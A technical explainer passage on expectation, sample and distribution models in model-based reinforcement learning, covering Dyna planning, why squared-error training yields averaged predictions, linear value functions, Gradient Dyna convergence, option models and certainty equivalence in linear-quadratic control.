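# Expectation Models and Sample Models in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

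## What does a model of the environment predict, and in what form?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated physical system or a real warehouse. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has an environment model, a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Sometimes a programmer can write this function by hand, as when the rules of a game are known, but more often the agent has to learn it from experience. The model lets the agent work out what an action would lead to without taking it.

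In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, so anyone building a model must choose what it outputs. An expectation model outputs the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. A sample model outputs a single outcome, and over many calls it produces each one about as often as the environment does. For the sum of twelve dice, an expectation model outputs 42 every time, while a sample model might output 39 on one call and 47 on the next.

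### The basic terms

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward (a single number) and a new state. A state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future; a decision problem with that property is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts, and gives a probability for every action in every state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

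$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

A value function gives the return that the agent can expect on average. The state value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Since every return consists of one reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation expresses this dependence:

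$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

The function $p(s',r|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ and reward $r$. An agent that knew $p$ could compute its values by arithmetic alone. Usually it does not know $p$ and uses an environment model instead.

The equation also assumes that the agent has access to the full state, which is rare outside games and simulations. In the more general setup that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives an observation from the environment and uses it to update its internal state, and its policy chooses actions based on that state. The agent's state matches the environment's only under the simplifying assumption that each observation completely reveals the environment's state. In practice, the agent's state is a feature vector, a list of numbers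 such as joint angles, checker counts or the outputs of a neural network. Most learned models take one feature vector as input and predict the next.

### Two ways to use a model

Planning is any computation that uses a model to improve a policy. It can run in the background throughout the agent's life or be concentrated just before each action.

The standard example of background planning is Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990. A Dyna agent treats simulated experience exactly like real experience. In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent takes an action, observes the reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and moves its estimate of the action value a small step of size $\alpha$ towards what it has just observed:

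$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,]$$

The agent stores the transition in its model. Then, $n$ times before its next real action, it picks a state and action from the past, uses the model to predict a reward and next state, and applies the same update to this simulated transition as to a real one.

Planning with a model can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs. McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (2026) use a maze with 47 states and a reward only at the goal. In the usual version of the experiment, an agent without planning takes about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated updates per real step, it takes about five episodes, and with fifty it takes three. Without planning, each trip to the goal teaches the agent roughly one more step of the route, working back from the goal. Simulated updates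 spread the goal's value back through the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start.

Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known method of planning just before an action. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current state over many simulated runs. Each run moves down the tree, favouring actions that have done well but sometimes trying new ones. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new node, simulates the rest of the run with a simple policy, and uses the resulting return to update the estimated value of every action along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value or the most visits, then searches again from the next state. This method did much to improve computer Go from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster strength a decade later. Those programs used the rules of Go as their model, while MuZero, a later DeepMind system,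 searches with a learned model.

Dyna-Q calls its model for one step at a time, from states the agent has visited, while tree search has to chain predictions, using the output of one call as the input to the next.

### Three forms of prediction

Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, set out the formal definitions that later work on the subject has tended to follow. Write $\boldsymbol\phi$ for the current feature vector, $a$ for the action, $\mathbf{x}_{t+1}$ for the next feature vector and $R_{t+1}$ for the next reward. All the models they define take $\boldsymbol\phi$ and $a$ as input and differ only in output. A distribution model outputs the probability of every possible result:

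$$\hat p(\boldsymbol\phi', r \,|\, \boldsymbol\phi, a) \approx \Pr[\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \boldsymbol\phi',\, R_{t+1} = r \,|\, \mathbf{x}_t = \boldsymbol\phi,\, A_t = a]$$

A sample model outputs one pair $(\boldsymbol\phi', r)$ drawn from such a distribution, and need not represent the distribution explicitly. An expectation model consists of two functions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\hat r$, which approximate the means of $\mathbf{x}_{t+1}$ and $R_{t+1}$, respectively, over all the occasions on which the agent had the features $\boldsymbol\phi$ and took action $a$. The policy that the agent followed while gathering the training data determines which occasions these averages include.

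Suppose an action drops a ball onto a peg, and the ball falls into a left tray or a right tray with equal probability. The first feature is 1 if the ball is in the left tray and the second is 1 if it is in the right tray, so the next feature vector is either (1,0) or (0,1). A distribution model returns both vectors with their probabilities, 0.5 each. A sample model returns (1,0) on some calls and (0,1) on others. An expectation model returns (0.5, 0.5) on every call.

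The vector (0.5, 0.5) describes an outcome that never occurs, since no ball lands half in each tray. A bigger problem is that environments that differ in important ways can have the same average. Suppose a board drops two balls, one over each tray, so that both go in or both bounce out with equal chances. Its average is also (0.5, 0.5), as is the average for a board on which each ball goes in or out independently of the other. Wan and colleagues use the case of two features that are each present half the time and never together, and point out that one can add a third feature that equals 1 only when the first two are both 1. The averages are then (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the single ball, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the two balls that move together and (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) for the independent ones. These three numbers determine the probability of every combination of the first two features.

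The remedy is sound, but specifying the full distribution of $m$ yes-or-no features this way takes an average for every nonempty combination of them, or $2^m - 1$ numbers. Twenty features already need more than a million. In a large problem, a person or a learning process has to decide which combinations are worth their own feature.

A planner uses the three outputs differently in the Bellman equation. If we ignore the reward and let $v$ be the agent's value function, a planner with the distribution model computes $0.5\,v(1,0) + 0.5\,v(0,1)$, the correct expected value of the next state. With the sample model, it computes $v(1,0)$ or $v(0,1)$ on each call, and the average over many calls approaches the expected value. With the expectation model, it computes $v(0.5, 0.5)$, the value of the average next state. Wan and colleagues prove that this equals the expected value whenever $v$ is a linear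 function of the features, but the two can differ when $v$ is nonlinear.

### Why so many models are expectation models

Plenty of people have built expectation models without setting out to. They train a neural network to predict the next state, they measure its mistakes by squared error, and the average comes out. Let $Y$ be the next feature vector, $\mathbf{m} = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ its mean given the current features and action, and $\hat y$ whatever the network outputs. Then

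$$\mathbb{E}\|Y - \hat y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Y - \mathbf{m}\|^2 + 2(\mathbf{m} - \hat y)^\top \mathbb{E}[Y - \mathbf{m}] + \|\mathbf{m} - \hat y\|^2$$
$$= \mathbb{E}\|Y - \mathbf{m}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{m} - \hat y\|^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $Y - \mathbf{m}$ averages to zero. The network's output does not affect $\mathbb{E}\|Y - \mathbf{m}\|^2$, so the network minimizes the loss by outputting the mean, which makes the last term zero. In the pegboard example, a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.5 wherever the ball goes. A network that always outputs (1, 0) has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1, so training favors the blend over either real outcome.

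The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same warning about deterministic networks with a squared-error loss, citing as an example the network that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues used in 2015 to predict frames of Atari games. The practice is still common. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict the features of large pretrained vision networks remain mostly deterministic. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes the standard predictor in its line of work as one that regresses a single future embedding (a feature vector learned by a network).

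Porcher and colleagues also consider absolute error, for which the best output is a median, and argue that it too falls between the real outcomes. This conclusion is weaker than the one for squared error. For a fair coin, every number between the two outcomes scores equally well under absolute error, and so do the outcomes themselves. If the odds are 60 to 40, the median is the more likely outcome.

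Writers usually sort models into deterministic and stochastic, which tends to obscure the form of their predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026), for instance, calls deterministic models simpler but warns that they may blur uncertain futures. But blurring is a property of expectation models, while a deterministic model is any model that always gives the same output for the same input. The table in Dyna-Q is deterministic but doesn't blur outcomes, because it stores the last outcome the agent observed for each state and action. In the pegboard example, it would return (1,0) if the last ball fell to the left and (0,1) if it fell to the right.

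### Chance in the environment and ignorance in the agent

The term $\mathbb{E}\|Y - \mathbf{m}\|^2$ left over from the derivation is the spread of the outcomes themselves, called aleatoric uncertainty. At the pegboard it is 0.5 however long the agent trains. The other term, $\|\mathbf{m} - \hat y\|^2$, is the squared distance between the network's output and the true mean. It comes from the agent's ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. After ten drops, the observed share of balls in the left tray is typically off by about 0.16; after a thousand, by about 0.016.

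A model can be uncertain for lack of data even when the environment has no randomness. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a confidence band along with its prediction, to a deterministic curve. After three observations the fit is plainly wrong over part of the range, and after ten it mostly matches. A small sample can also hide randomness that is there. If the agent has dropped one ball and it went left, the best fit to the data is (1,0), with all the probability on left, and the model looks confident and deterministic.

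The distinction between learnable error and noise matters in exploration. Some agents receive a bonus for visiting places where their model predicts badly, since there may be something to learn there. If the bonus is the raw prediction error, an agent can keep collecting it forever by repeating a transition whose outcome is random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes to estimate the error that a fully trained model would still make and subtract it, so that the bonus for a purely random transition fades to zero. The paper concedes that this separation is less clean for a real network than in theory, because the error that remains after a given training procedure includes both noise and anything learnable that the network failed to learn.

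A third source of apparent randomness is hard to classify as either chance or ignorance. The environment may be deterministic while the agent's features leave out whatever decides the outcome. The survey's example is an agent with a first-person view, whose current observation leaves out whatever is behind it, even if earlier observations showed it. *EpicWorldModel* gives a more concrete case, a robot that must go to a fridge its camera does not currently show. The fridge's location is not random, but a single-output predictor can at best memorise where fridges stood in the training data, say to the robot's right. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, note that function approximation, which computes everything from a limited set of features, can by itself make a deterministic environment appear stochastic.

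Wan and colleagues give the exact form of the blend. Let $H_{\boldsymbol\phi}$ be the set of states that share the feature vector $\boldsymbol\phi$, $\eta(s)$ the share of time that the data-gathering policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu(\boldsymbol\phi)$ the total of those shares over $H_{\boldsymbol\phi}$. The best possible expectation model is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^*(\boldsymbol\phi, a) = \frac{\sum_{s \in H_{\boldsymbol\phi}} \eta(s)\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}(S_{t+1}) \,|\, S_t = s, A_t = a]}{\mu(\boldsymbol\phi)}$$

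Suppose instead that the pegboard is deterministic. It tilts left or right, and the tilt fully determines where the ball goes, but the features don't include it. If the agent's policy leads it to left-tilted boards 90% of the time, the best expectation model outputs (0.9, 0.1), and a sample model trained on the same data outputs (1, 0) on 90% of its calls. If the policy then changes so that the agent encounters more right-tilted boards, both models become wrong, even though the environment's rules have not changed. Adding the tilt to the features would solve this problem, but collecting more data under the old policy would not.

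Memory can often supply the missing feature. The simplest approach is to join the last few observations into one longer state. A recurrent network needs no fixed window because it carries a summary of the past from step to step. This is probably the most popular solution, according to the survey. Other systems keep explicit probabilities over the hidden states or write to an external memory. None of these methods can recover information that never reached the agent, so in most real tasks some apparent randomness remains and the model has to represent it.

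### What each form costs

An expectation model and a sample model both output one feature vector and one reward, so with $m$ features the output is about $m$ numbers long. A distribution can take far more numbers to describe. Wan and colleagues measure its size by its moments, the successive averages that describe its shape. The mean takes $m$ numbers, the second moment $m \times m$ and the third $m \times m \times m$, so with 100 features they take 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 numbers. Designers usually keep the output smaller by assuming a shape for the distribution, most often a Gaussian, which the mean and second moment fully describe. A Gaussian would fit the pegboard example badly, because its peak is at its mean and the model would therefore make (0.5, 0.5) the most likely result.

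The sources differ somewhat on how hard a sample model is to learn. Wan and colleagues call sample models a more practical alternative to distribution models because their output stays small. According to McGill University's slides, however, the distribution still has to be learned, even if nobody writes it down. A small output makes the model convenient to call, but during training the network still has to capture which outcomes occur together and how often. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that learning either a sample or a distribution model could be intractable in an arbitrary stochastic environment. A sample model is easier to produce when a person writes it by hand. A few lines of code can simulate rolling twelve dice, whereas a table of the probabilities of all 61 possible sums takes some care.

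| Model | Output for $m$ features | Learning it from data | Calls to estimate one action's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | every outcome with its probability | hardest in general; feasible for small problems or simple shapes | one, plus a value estimate for each outcome |
| Sample | one vector of $m$ numbers | has to capture the whole distribution, if only implicitly | one per draw, and many draws |
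| Expectation | one vector of $m$ numbers | ordinary regression | one |

Whether sampling is more efficient than listing every outcome depends on how many outcomes there are. Suppose that an action has $b$ equally likely next states, that the agent already has the correct value for each, and that its estimate for the action starts with an error of 1. A planner with a distribution model removes the error entirely, using $b$ value estimates. A planner that averages $t$ sampled outcomes typically has a remaining error of $\sqrt{(b-1)/(bt)}$. For the two trays, where $b = 2$, listing both outcomes is better, since two draws still leave an error of 0.5. With 100 possible next states, ten draws remove about two thirds of the error with a tenth of the work, and the planner can use the remaining computation on other states. An expectation model needs one call and one value estimate however large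 $b$ is, which is an advantage when the value of the average outcome is close enough to the average value of the outcomes.

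## When can a planner use averaged predictions without loss?

Averaged predictions are enough in two well-understood cases. If the value function is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the average outcome equals the average value of the possible outcomes, which is what the planner needs. If the environment is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is added to the next state, the average outcome has the wrong value, but the planner still picks the right action.

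### Value functions that are linear in the features

A linear value function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so $v(\boldsymbol\phi) = \mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol\phi$. Suppose the pegboard has one ball, and the weight is 6 for the left tray and 2 for the right tray. The outcome has value 6 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 4. The averaged vector (0.5, 0.5) has value $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2$, which is also 4.

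Wan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features and any distribution of outcomes. A planner that evaluates a policy $\pi$ with a distribution model moves its estimate for $\boldsymbol\phi$ towards an update target, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the model's probabilities in it. Each action contributes the amount below, weighted by the policy's probability of taking that action:

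$$\sum_{\boldsymbol\phi', r} [\,r + \gamma v(\boldsymbol\phi')\,]\;\hat p(\boldsymbol\phi', r|\boldsymbol\phi, a)$$

This sum splits into a reward part and a value part. The reward part, $\sum r\,\hat p(\boldsymbol\phi', r|\boldsymbol\phi, a)$, is by definition the mean reward $\hat r(\boldsymbol\phi, a)$. In the value part, the weights are the same for every outcome, so they can move outside the sum:

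$$\gamma \sum_{\boldsymbol\phi', r} \hat p(\boldsymbol\phi', r|\boldsymbol\phi, a)\,\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol\phi' = \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \sum_{\boldsymbol\phi', r} \hat p(\boldsymbol\phi', r|\boldsymbol\phi, a)\,\boldsymbol\phi' = \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol\phi, a)$$

The sum that remains is the mean next feature vector. The whole target is therefore

$$\sum_a \pi(a|\boldsymbol\phi)\,[\,\hat r(\boldsymbol\phi, a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol\phi, a)\,]$$

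and an expectation model supplies everything in it. Since the targets are equal at every step, a planner that starts from the same weights and updates the same feature vectors ends with the same weights under either model.

The value of the average outcome equals the average value of the outcomes for every possible distribution only if the value function is linear, possibly with a constant added. The equality must hold for every mixture of two outcomes, so the value function has to run in a straight line between any two feature vectors. A nonlinear value function can still give the right answer for particular distributions, but Wan and colleagues conclude that planners that use an expectation model should have a linear value function.

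Kudashkina and colleagues represent the terminal state as a vector of zeros. A linear value function with no constant term correctly values this vector at zero, since no reward follows. The model can then average the chance of ending into its prediction. If an action ends the task a quarter of the time and otherwise puts the ball in the left tray, the average vector is (0.75, 0), with a value of 4.5. Kudashkina and colleagues also extend the equivalence from evaluating a fixed policy to improving one. The target then uses the largest value over the available actions, which is the same under both models because they give the same value for each action. This works for planners that update state values but not for those that update action values, which already include a choice made after the outcome is known.

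### Building features that make the value linear

A linear value function seems severely restrictive. In the earlier example of boards with two trays, suppose the agent earns 10 if both trays are full and nothing otherwise. No pair of weights on the two tray features can express this. A nonlinear function can, as 10 times the product of the features, but it gives the averaged vector (0.5, 0.5) a value of 2.5 whichever board the agent faces. The true expected value is 0 for the single ball, 5 for the two balls that move together, and 2.5 for the two independent balls.

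Adding a feature that equals 1 only when both trays are full makes the value function linear again, with a weight of 10 on that feature and 0 on the others. Multiplying the feature's average for each of the three boards by 10 then gives the right values of 0, 5 and 2.5. A constant and three weights can match any values for the four combinations of two yes-or-no features. Wan and colleagues defend the requirement that the value be linear in the features by pointing out that the features can be any function of the state and that a neural network can learn them.

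In the extreme case of one-hot features, the vector has one entry for each state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. Each entry of the average next vector is then the probability of the corresponding state, so the expectation model is a distribution model. For the sum of twelve dice, a one-hot vector has 61 entries, and its average gives the probability of every sum from 12 to 72. If the only feature is the sum itself, the average is 42, which is enough only if the value changes linearly with the sum. Between these extremes, the designer or the learning process can add the features that matter for value and leave out the rest of the distribution.

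*Dyna Planning using a Feature Based Generative Model* (2018) objects that expectation models do not work for planning with neural networks or other nonlinear approximators. The objection is fair for a model that predicts the average of a network's inputs, because the network applies a nonlinear function to that average. But the last layer of a value network is usually linear, so the value is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. An expectation model that predicts those activations meets the linearity condition. Kudashkina and colleagues similarly argue that the part of the agent that constructs its state, such as a recurrent network, can supply whatever nonlinearity the problem needs.

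This answer is limited because planning adjusts the weights but not the features, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge in slides on their work. The agent has to learn good features some other way, and whenever they change, the model has to learn to predict the new ones. Features that make the current policy's value linear may also fail to do so for a better policy. Value-equivalent models avoid predicting average features because they are trained only to produce correct values and rewards.

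### When the model is linear too

The proof assumes that the model outputs the true mean, which a learned model may be unable to do. The simplest kind is a linear expectation model, which multiplies the current feature vector by a matrix $\mathbf{F}$ to predict the next one and takes a weighted sum of the features, $\mathbf{b}^\top \boldsymbol\phi$, to predict the reward. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, use such a model to extend Dyna beyond tables of states. After each real step, the agent adjusts $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. It then picks feature vectors to plan from, predicts what follows each one, and makes the update known as TD(0):

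$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{b}^\top\boldsymbol\phi + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{F}\boldsymbol\phi - \mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol\phi\,]\,\boldsymbol\phi$$

The weights stop changing when the bracket is zero for every $\boldsymbol\phi$, which requires

$$\mathbf{w} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{F}^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{b}$$

This solution does not depend on which vectors the agent plans from, so the agent can choose them to speed up planning, as long as they span the feature space. Sutton and colleagues also prove that if $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the best least-squares fit to a set of data, this solution is the one that least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) computes directly from the same data. So for a single policy, planning with this linear model loses nothing compared with LSTD, even where the model predicts individual transitions badly.

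Planning with a linear model can go wrong when the agent gathers data with one policy and evaluates another. The model then needs a separate matrix $\mathbf{F}_a$ for each action. A least-squares fit makes the errors of each matrix cancel when they are weighted by how often the data-gathering policy took that action in each state. The policy under evaluation takes the action in different proportions, so the errors need not cancel under that policy. Wan and colleagues prove that, in general, planning with the best linear model leads to different weights from learning on real experience. Planning with the best nonlinear model leads to the same weights, because that model gives the exact mean for every feature vector.

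Their example has two states and two actions, each of which either moves the agent to the other state or leaves it where it is. A single feature describes the state, with the value 0.5 in the first and −0.1 in the second. A linear model predicts the next feature by multiplying the current one by a single number for each action, and one number can't always fit both states. If an action led to either state with equal probability, the average next feature would be 0.2 from both states, so the model would have to multiply by 0.4 in the first and by −2 in the second. Planning with the best linear model gives the value estimate a weight of 0.953, which puts the value of the first state at about 0.48. Learning from real transitions gives a weight of 8.89 and a value of about 4.4.

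Wan and colleagues do not state the reward or the discount factor behind these figures, so the size of the gap matters less than the general proof that a gap can exist. The weight of 8.89 also gives inaccurate values. The single feature has opposite signs in the two states, so any nonzero weight gives them values of opposite sign, although their true values must share a sign because only one action in one state has a nonzero reward. "Without loss" means that the planner does as well as it would with the full distribution and the same features, so its values can still be inaccurate if the features are poor.

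### Keeping the updates from diverging

Planning updates may fail to reach a solution even when one exists. Take a linear model that turns the feature vector (0, 1) into (3, 0), and (1, 0) into (0, 0), with all rewards zero and $\gamma = 0.9$. The features vanish after two steps, so the correct weights are zero. Suppose the agent plans from (1, 1) with both weights equal to 1. The current estimate is 2, but the predicted next vector is (3, 0), which gives a target of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so the update raises both weights. This raises the target more than the estimate, so the next update raises the weights again. An agent that gathered experience by following the policy would soon reach (3, 0), where the target is 0 and the update would sharply lower the first weight. An agent that chooses where to plan from may never update from (3, 0), so its weights can keep growing.

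Sutton and colleagues guarantee convergence of the TD(0) update only when the numerical radius of $\mathbf{F}$ is at most 1. The numerical radius is the largest value of $\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{F}\mathbf{z}$ over all unit vectors $\mathbf{z}$, and measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector along the vector's own direction. In the example it is 1.5. They point out that features cannot grow without limit in a real finite environment, but their condition also excludes harmless matrices like this one.

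Wan and colleagues show that planning with TD(0) can diverge even with the best nonlinear model, because the average update equals the one on real data gathered under another policy, and such updates can diverge. They test this on a small problem that Leemon Baird devised in 1995 to make TD(0) fail. The weights diverge with both a linear model and a neural network of 200 hidden units.

The alternative they propose, Gradient Dyna, minimizes an explicit measure of error. Let $\Delta = \hat r(\boldsymbol\phi, a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol\phi, a) - \mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol\phi$ be the gap between target and estimate. The average TD(0) update is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\boldsymbol\phi]$, which is zero at the solution. Gradient Dyna measures how far this average is from zero:

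$$J(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\boldsymbol\phi]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol\phi\boldsymbol\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\boldsymbol\phi]$$

This function is quadratic in the weights and never negative, so small downhill steps cannot make the weights diverge. In the example above, a downhill step lowers the first weight and raises the second, which narrows the gap, while TD(0) raises both and widens it.

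The gradient is a product of three averages, and a single simulated transition cannot estimate such a product without bias. Gradient Dyna therefore keeps a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ that gradually learns the product of two of them, and uses the current transition for the other:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \alpha\,\mathbf{V}\Delta\boldsymbol\phi$$
$$\mathbf{V} \leftarrow \mathbf{V} + \beta\,[\,(\gamma\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol\phi, a) - \boldsymbol\phi)\,\boldsymbol\phi^\top - \mathbf{V}\boldsymbol\phi\boldsymbol\phi^\top\,]$$

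With 100 features, $\mathbf{V}$ has 10,000 entries, as many as the matrix of a linear model for one action. Wan and colleagues prove that the method converges with linear and nonlinear models, even inaccurate ones, if the features are bounded and linearly independent, the solution is unique, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

On Baird's problem, Gradient Dyna remained stable but settled at a root-mean-square error of 2.0 instead of finding the true values. Wan and colleagues then tried two standard tasks, a grid of four rooms and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They made both stochastic by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 30% of the time. In each task, the agent learned a neural-network expectation model while it acted, made one planning update per real step, and evaluated a policy different from the one it was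 following. In both, Gradient Dyna converged to the solution that LSTD finds from two million steps of real data. These are small problems with hand-designed features and fixed policies, so they support the convergence result but do not test the claim that a network can learn features good enough for a linear value function.

### Averaging over whole behaviors

Sutton has gone on using expectation models for planning over longer stretches of time. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the hallway". Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each option a model that predicts the average discounted reward collected on the way and the average feature vector at the end. If the option starts at time $t$ and lasts $K$ steps, the second prediction approximates

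$$\mathbb{E}[\,\gamma^K\,\mathbf{x}(S_{t+K})\,]$$

The discount is inside the average because an option's length can be random. If an option always ends in the hallway, after two steps half the time and four steps the other half, the entry for the hallway with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $(0.81 + 0.656)/2$, or about 0.73. The planner can then compare options of different lengths with one another and with single actions.

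The introductory experiment uses two rooms with 72 cells, a goal in the second room and a field of penalties between the start and the hallway. The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps while it learned linear models of the four movements and of an option for reaching the hallway. Planning with the models was near-optimal after about 20,000 steps of training. The experiment is good evidence that planning with options works, but it could not reveal any loss from averaging, because the features were one-hot and each model's matrix was therefore a table of discounted probabilities for where the movement or option would end.

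For larger problems, Sutton and colleagues defend predicting averages partly because a general distribution model would be very large. They also argue that no model can be complete, because the world is so much larger than the agent, and that predicting averages is one reasonable way to handle this. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of planning and learning at several time scales, describes a full distribution over stopping states as the most expressive kind of option model. It also warns that models of long options can accumulate bias because they learn partly from their own predictions.

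In August 2025 Sutton presented OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent whose parts all learn continually. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent repeats: construct features, pose a subtask for each feature, learn an option that solves it, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. The last four steps go back to the 1999 paper that introduced options, and the 2022 work follows the same sequence. Amii does not specify whether the models predict averages. If they do, the argument for averages depends on the first step, which must produce features in which the value is linear. In a lecture that The Tech (2026) reported, Sutton argued that the agent must find such abstractions for itself while it runs, because the world is too complex for designers to supply them in advance.

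### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Economists reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. Henri Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under some conditions, a decision-maker who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean takes the same first action as one who accounts for the full uncertainty. The online notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Theil with an earlier version of the result in 1954 and Herbert Simon with the term "certainty equivalence" in 1956.

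The standard conditions are easiest to see with a single number $x$ as the state and a single number $u$ as the action. The next state is $x' = ax + bu + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, whatever the state and action. Each step costs $Qx^2 + Ru^2$, so the agent wants to keep the state near zero without too much effort. Suppose that the cost of everything after the next state is $Px'^2 + c$, for some constants $P$ and $c$. Its expected value is

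$$\mathbb{E}[P(ax + bu + \varepsilon)^2] + c = P(ax+bu)^2 + 2P(ax+bu)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + P\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + c$$
$$= P(ax+bu)^2 + P\sigma^2 + c$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The noise contributes only $P\sigma^2$, which is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is cheapest. That action is

$$u^* = -\frac{abP}{R + b^2P}\,x$$

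with no $\sigma$ in it. For $a = b = P = R = 1$ and $x = 4$, the best action is −2. Leaving out $Qx^2$ and $c$, which are the same for every action, it costs 8 without noise and 17 with a noise variance of 9. Doing nothing costs 16 without noise and 25 with it. A planner that uses the average next state underestimates every cost by 9 and still makes the right choice.

The argument also works for longer horizons. Since $u^*$ is a fixed multiple of $x$, substituting it back gives a total cost that is again a constant times $x^2$ plus another constant, so the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives this explanation for systems with many state variables and no limits on states or actions. The argument would generally fail with a limit on the action, because the best action would stop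 being proportional to the state once it hit the limit, and the remaining cost would no longer be a single quadratic.

Certainty equivalence lets a firm or an engineer treat forecasting and decision-making as separate problems. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* describes first finding the best plan under perfect foresight, then replacing the unknown future values with forecasts. Bricker's *QCLD Intro* gives a classic application, in which Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth planned a factory's production and workforce from its inventory and its previous workforce. Under the model's assumptions, a manager needs to forecast average demand but not its spread.

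This breaks as soon as the noise depends on the action. Suppose that the effect of the action is itself uncertain, so that $x' = ax + (b + \delta)u$, where $\delta$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The average next state is still $ax + bu$, but the expected cost is now

$$Ru^2 + P(ax+bu)^2 + Ps^2u^2$$

and the last term grows with the square of the action. The best action becomes $-abPx/(R + b^2P + Ps^2)$, which is more cautious. With the same numbers as before and $s = 1$, it is −1.33, with an expected cost of 10.7. The planner that uses averages still chooses −2, expects a cost of 8 and pays 12 on average. Noise that grows with the state, which *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) also includes in its equations, works less directly. It leaves the final action unchanged but makes large states more expensive, which changes the actions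 before it.

Planning with averages can make a system unstable as well as raise its cost. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is easy to find systems that become mean-square unstable when the controller is designed without regard to such noise, meaning that the average square of the state fails to settle. Suppose that $x' = 1.5x + (1+\delta)u$, so the state grows by half at each step if left alone, and that $\delta$ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.7. If the penalty on control effort is almost zero, a planner that uses averages chooses $u = -1.5x$, because this makes the average next state exactly zero. But the average of $x'^2$ is then $1.5^2 \times 0.7^2$, or about 1.10, times $x^2$, so the mean square of the state and the expected cost grow by about 10% at every step, even though the mean stays at zero. If the noise is normally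 distributed, most runs still shrink towards zero, and rare runs with very large states account for the growth. The smaller correction $u = -x$ leaves an average error of half the current state, but it multiplies the mean square by only $0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74$ at each step, so the state settles down.

An expectation model can handle this noise if it has the right features. The cost is quadratic in $x$ but linear in $x^2$, so a model that predicts the averages of both $x'$ and $x'^2$ captures the spread of the outcomes. In the example with $x = 4$ and $s = 1$, it would predict an average square of 8 for the action −2, whereas squaring the average state gives only 4. The planner would then compute the true cost of 12 and prefer the more cautious action.

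## Why does the average outcome give the wrong value?

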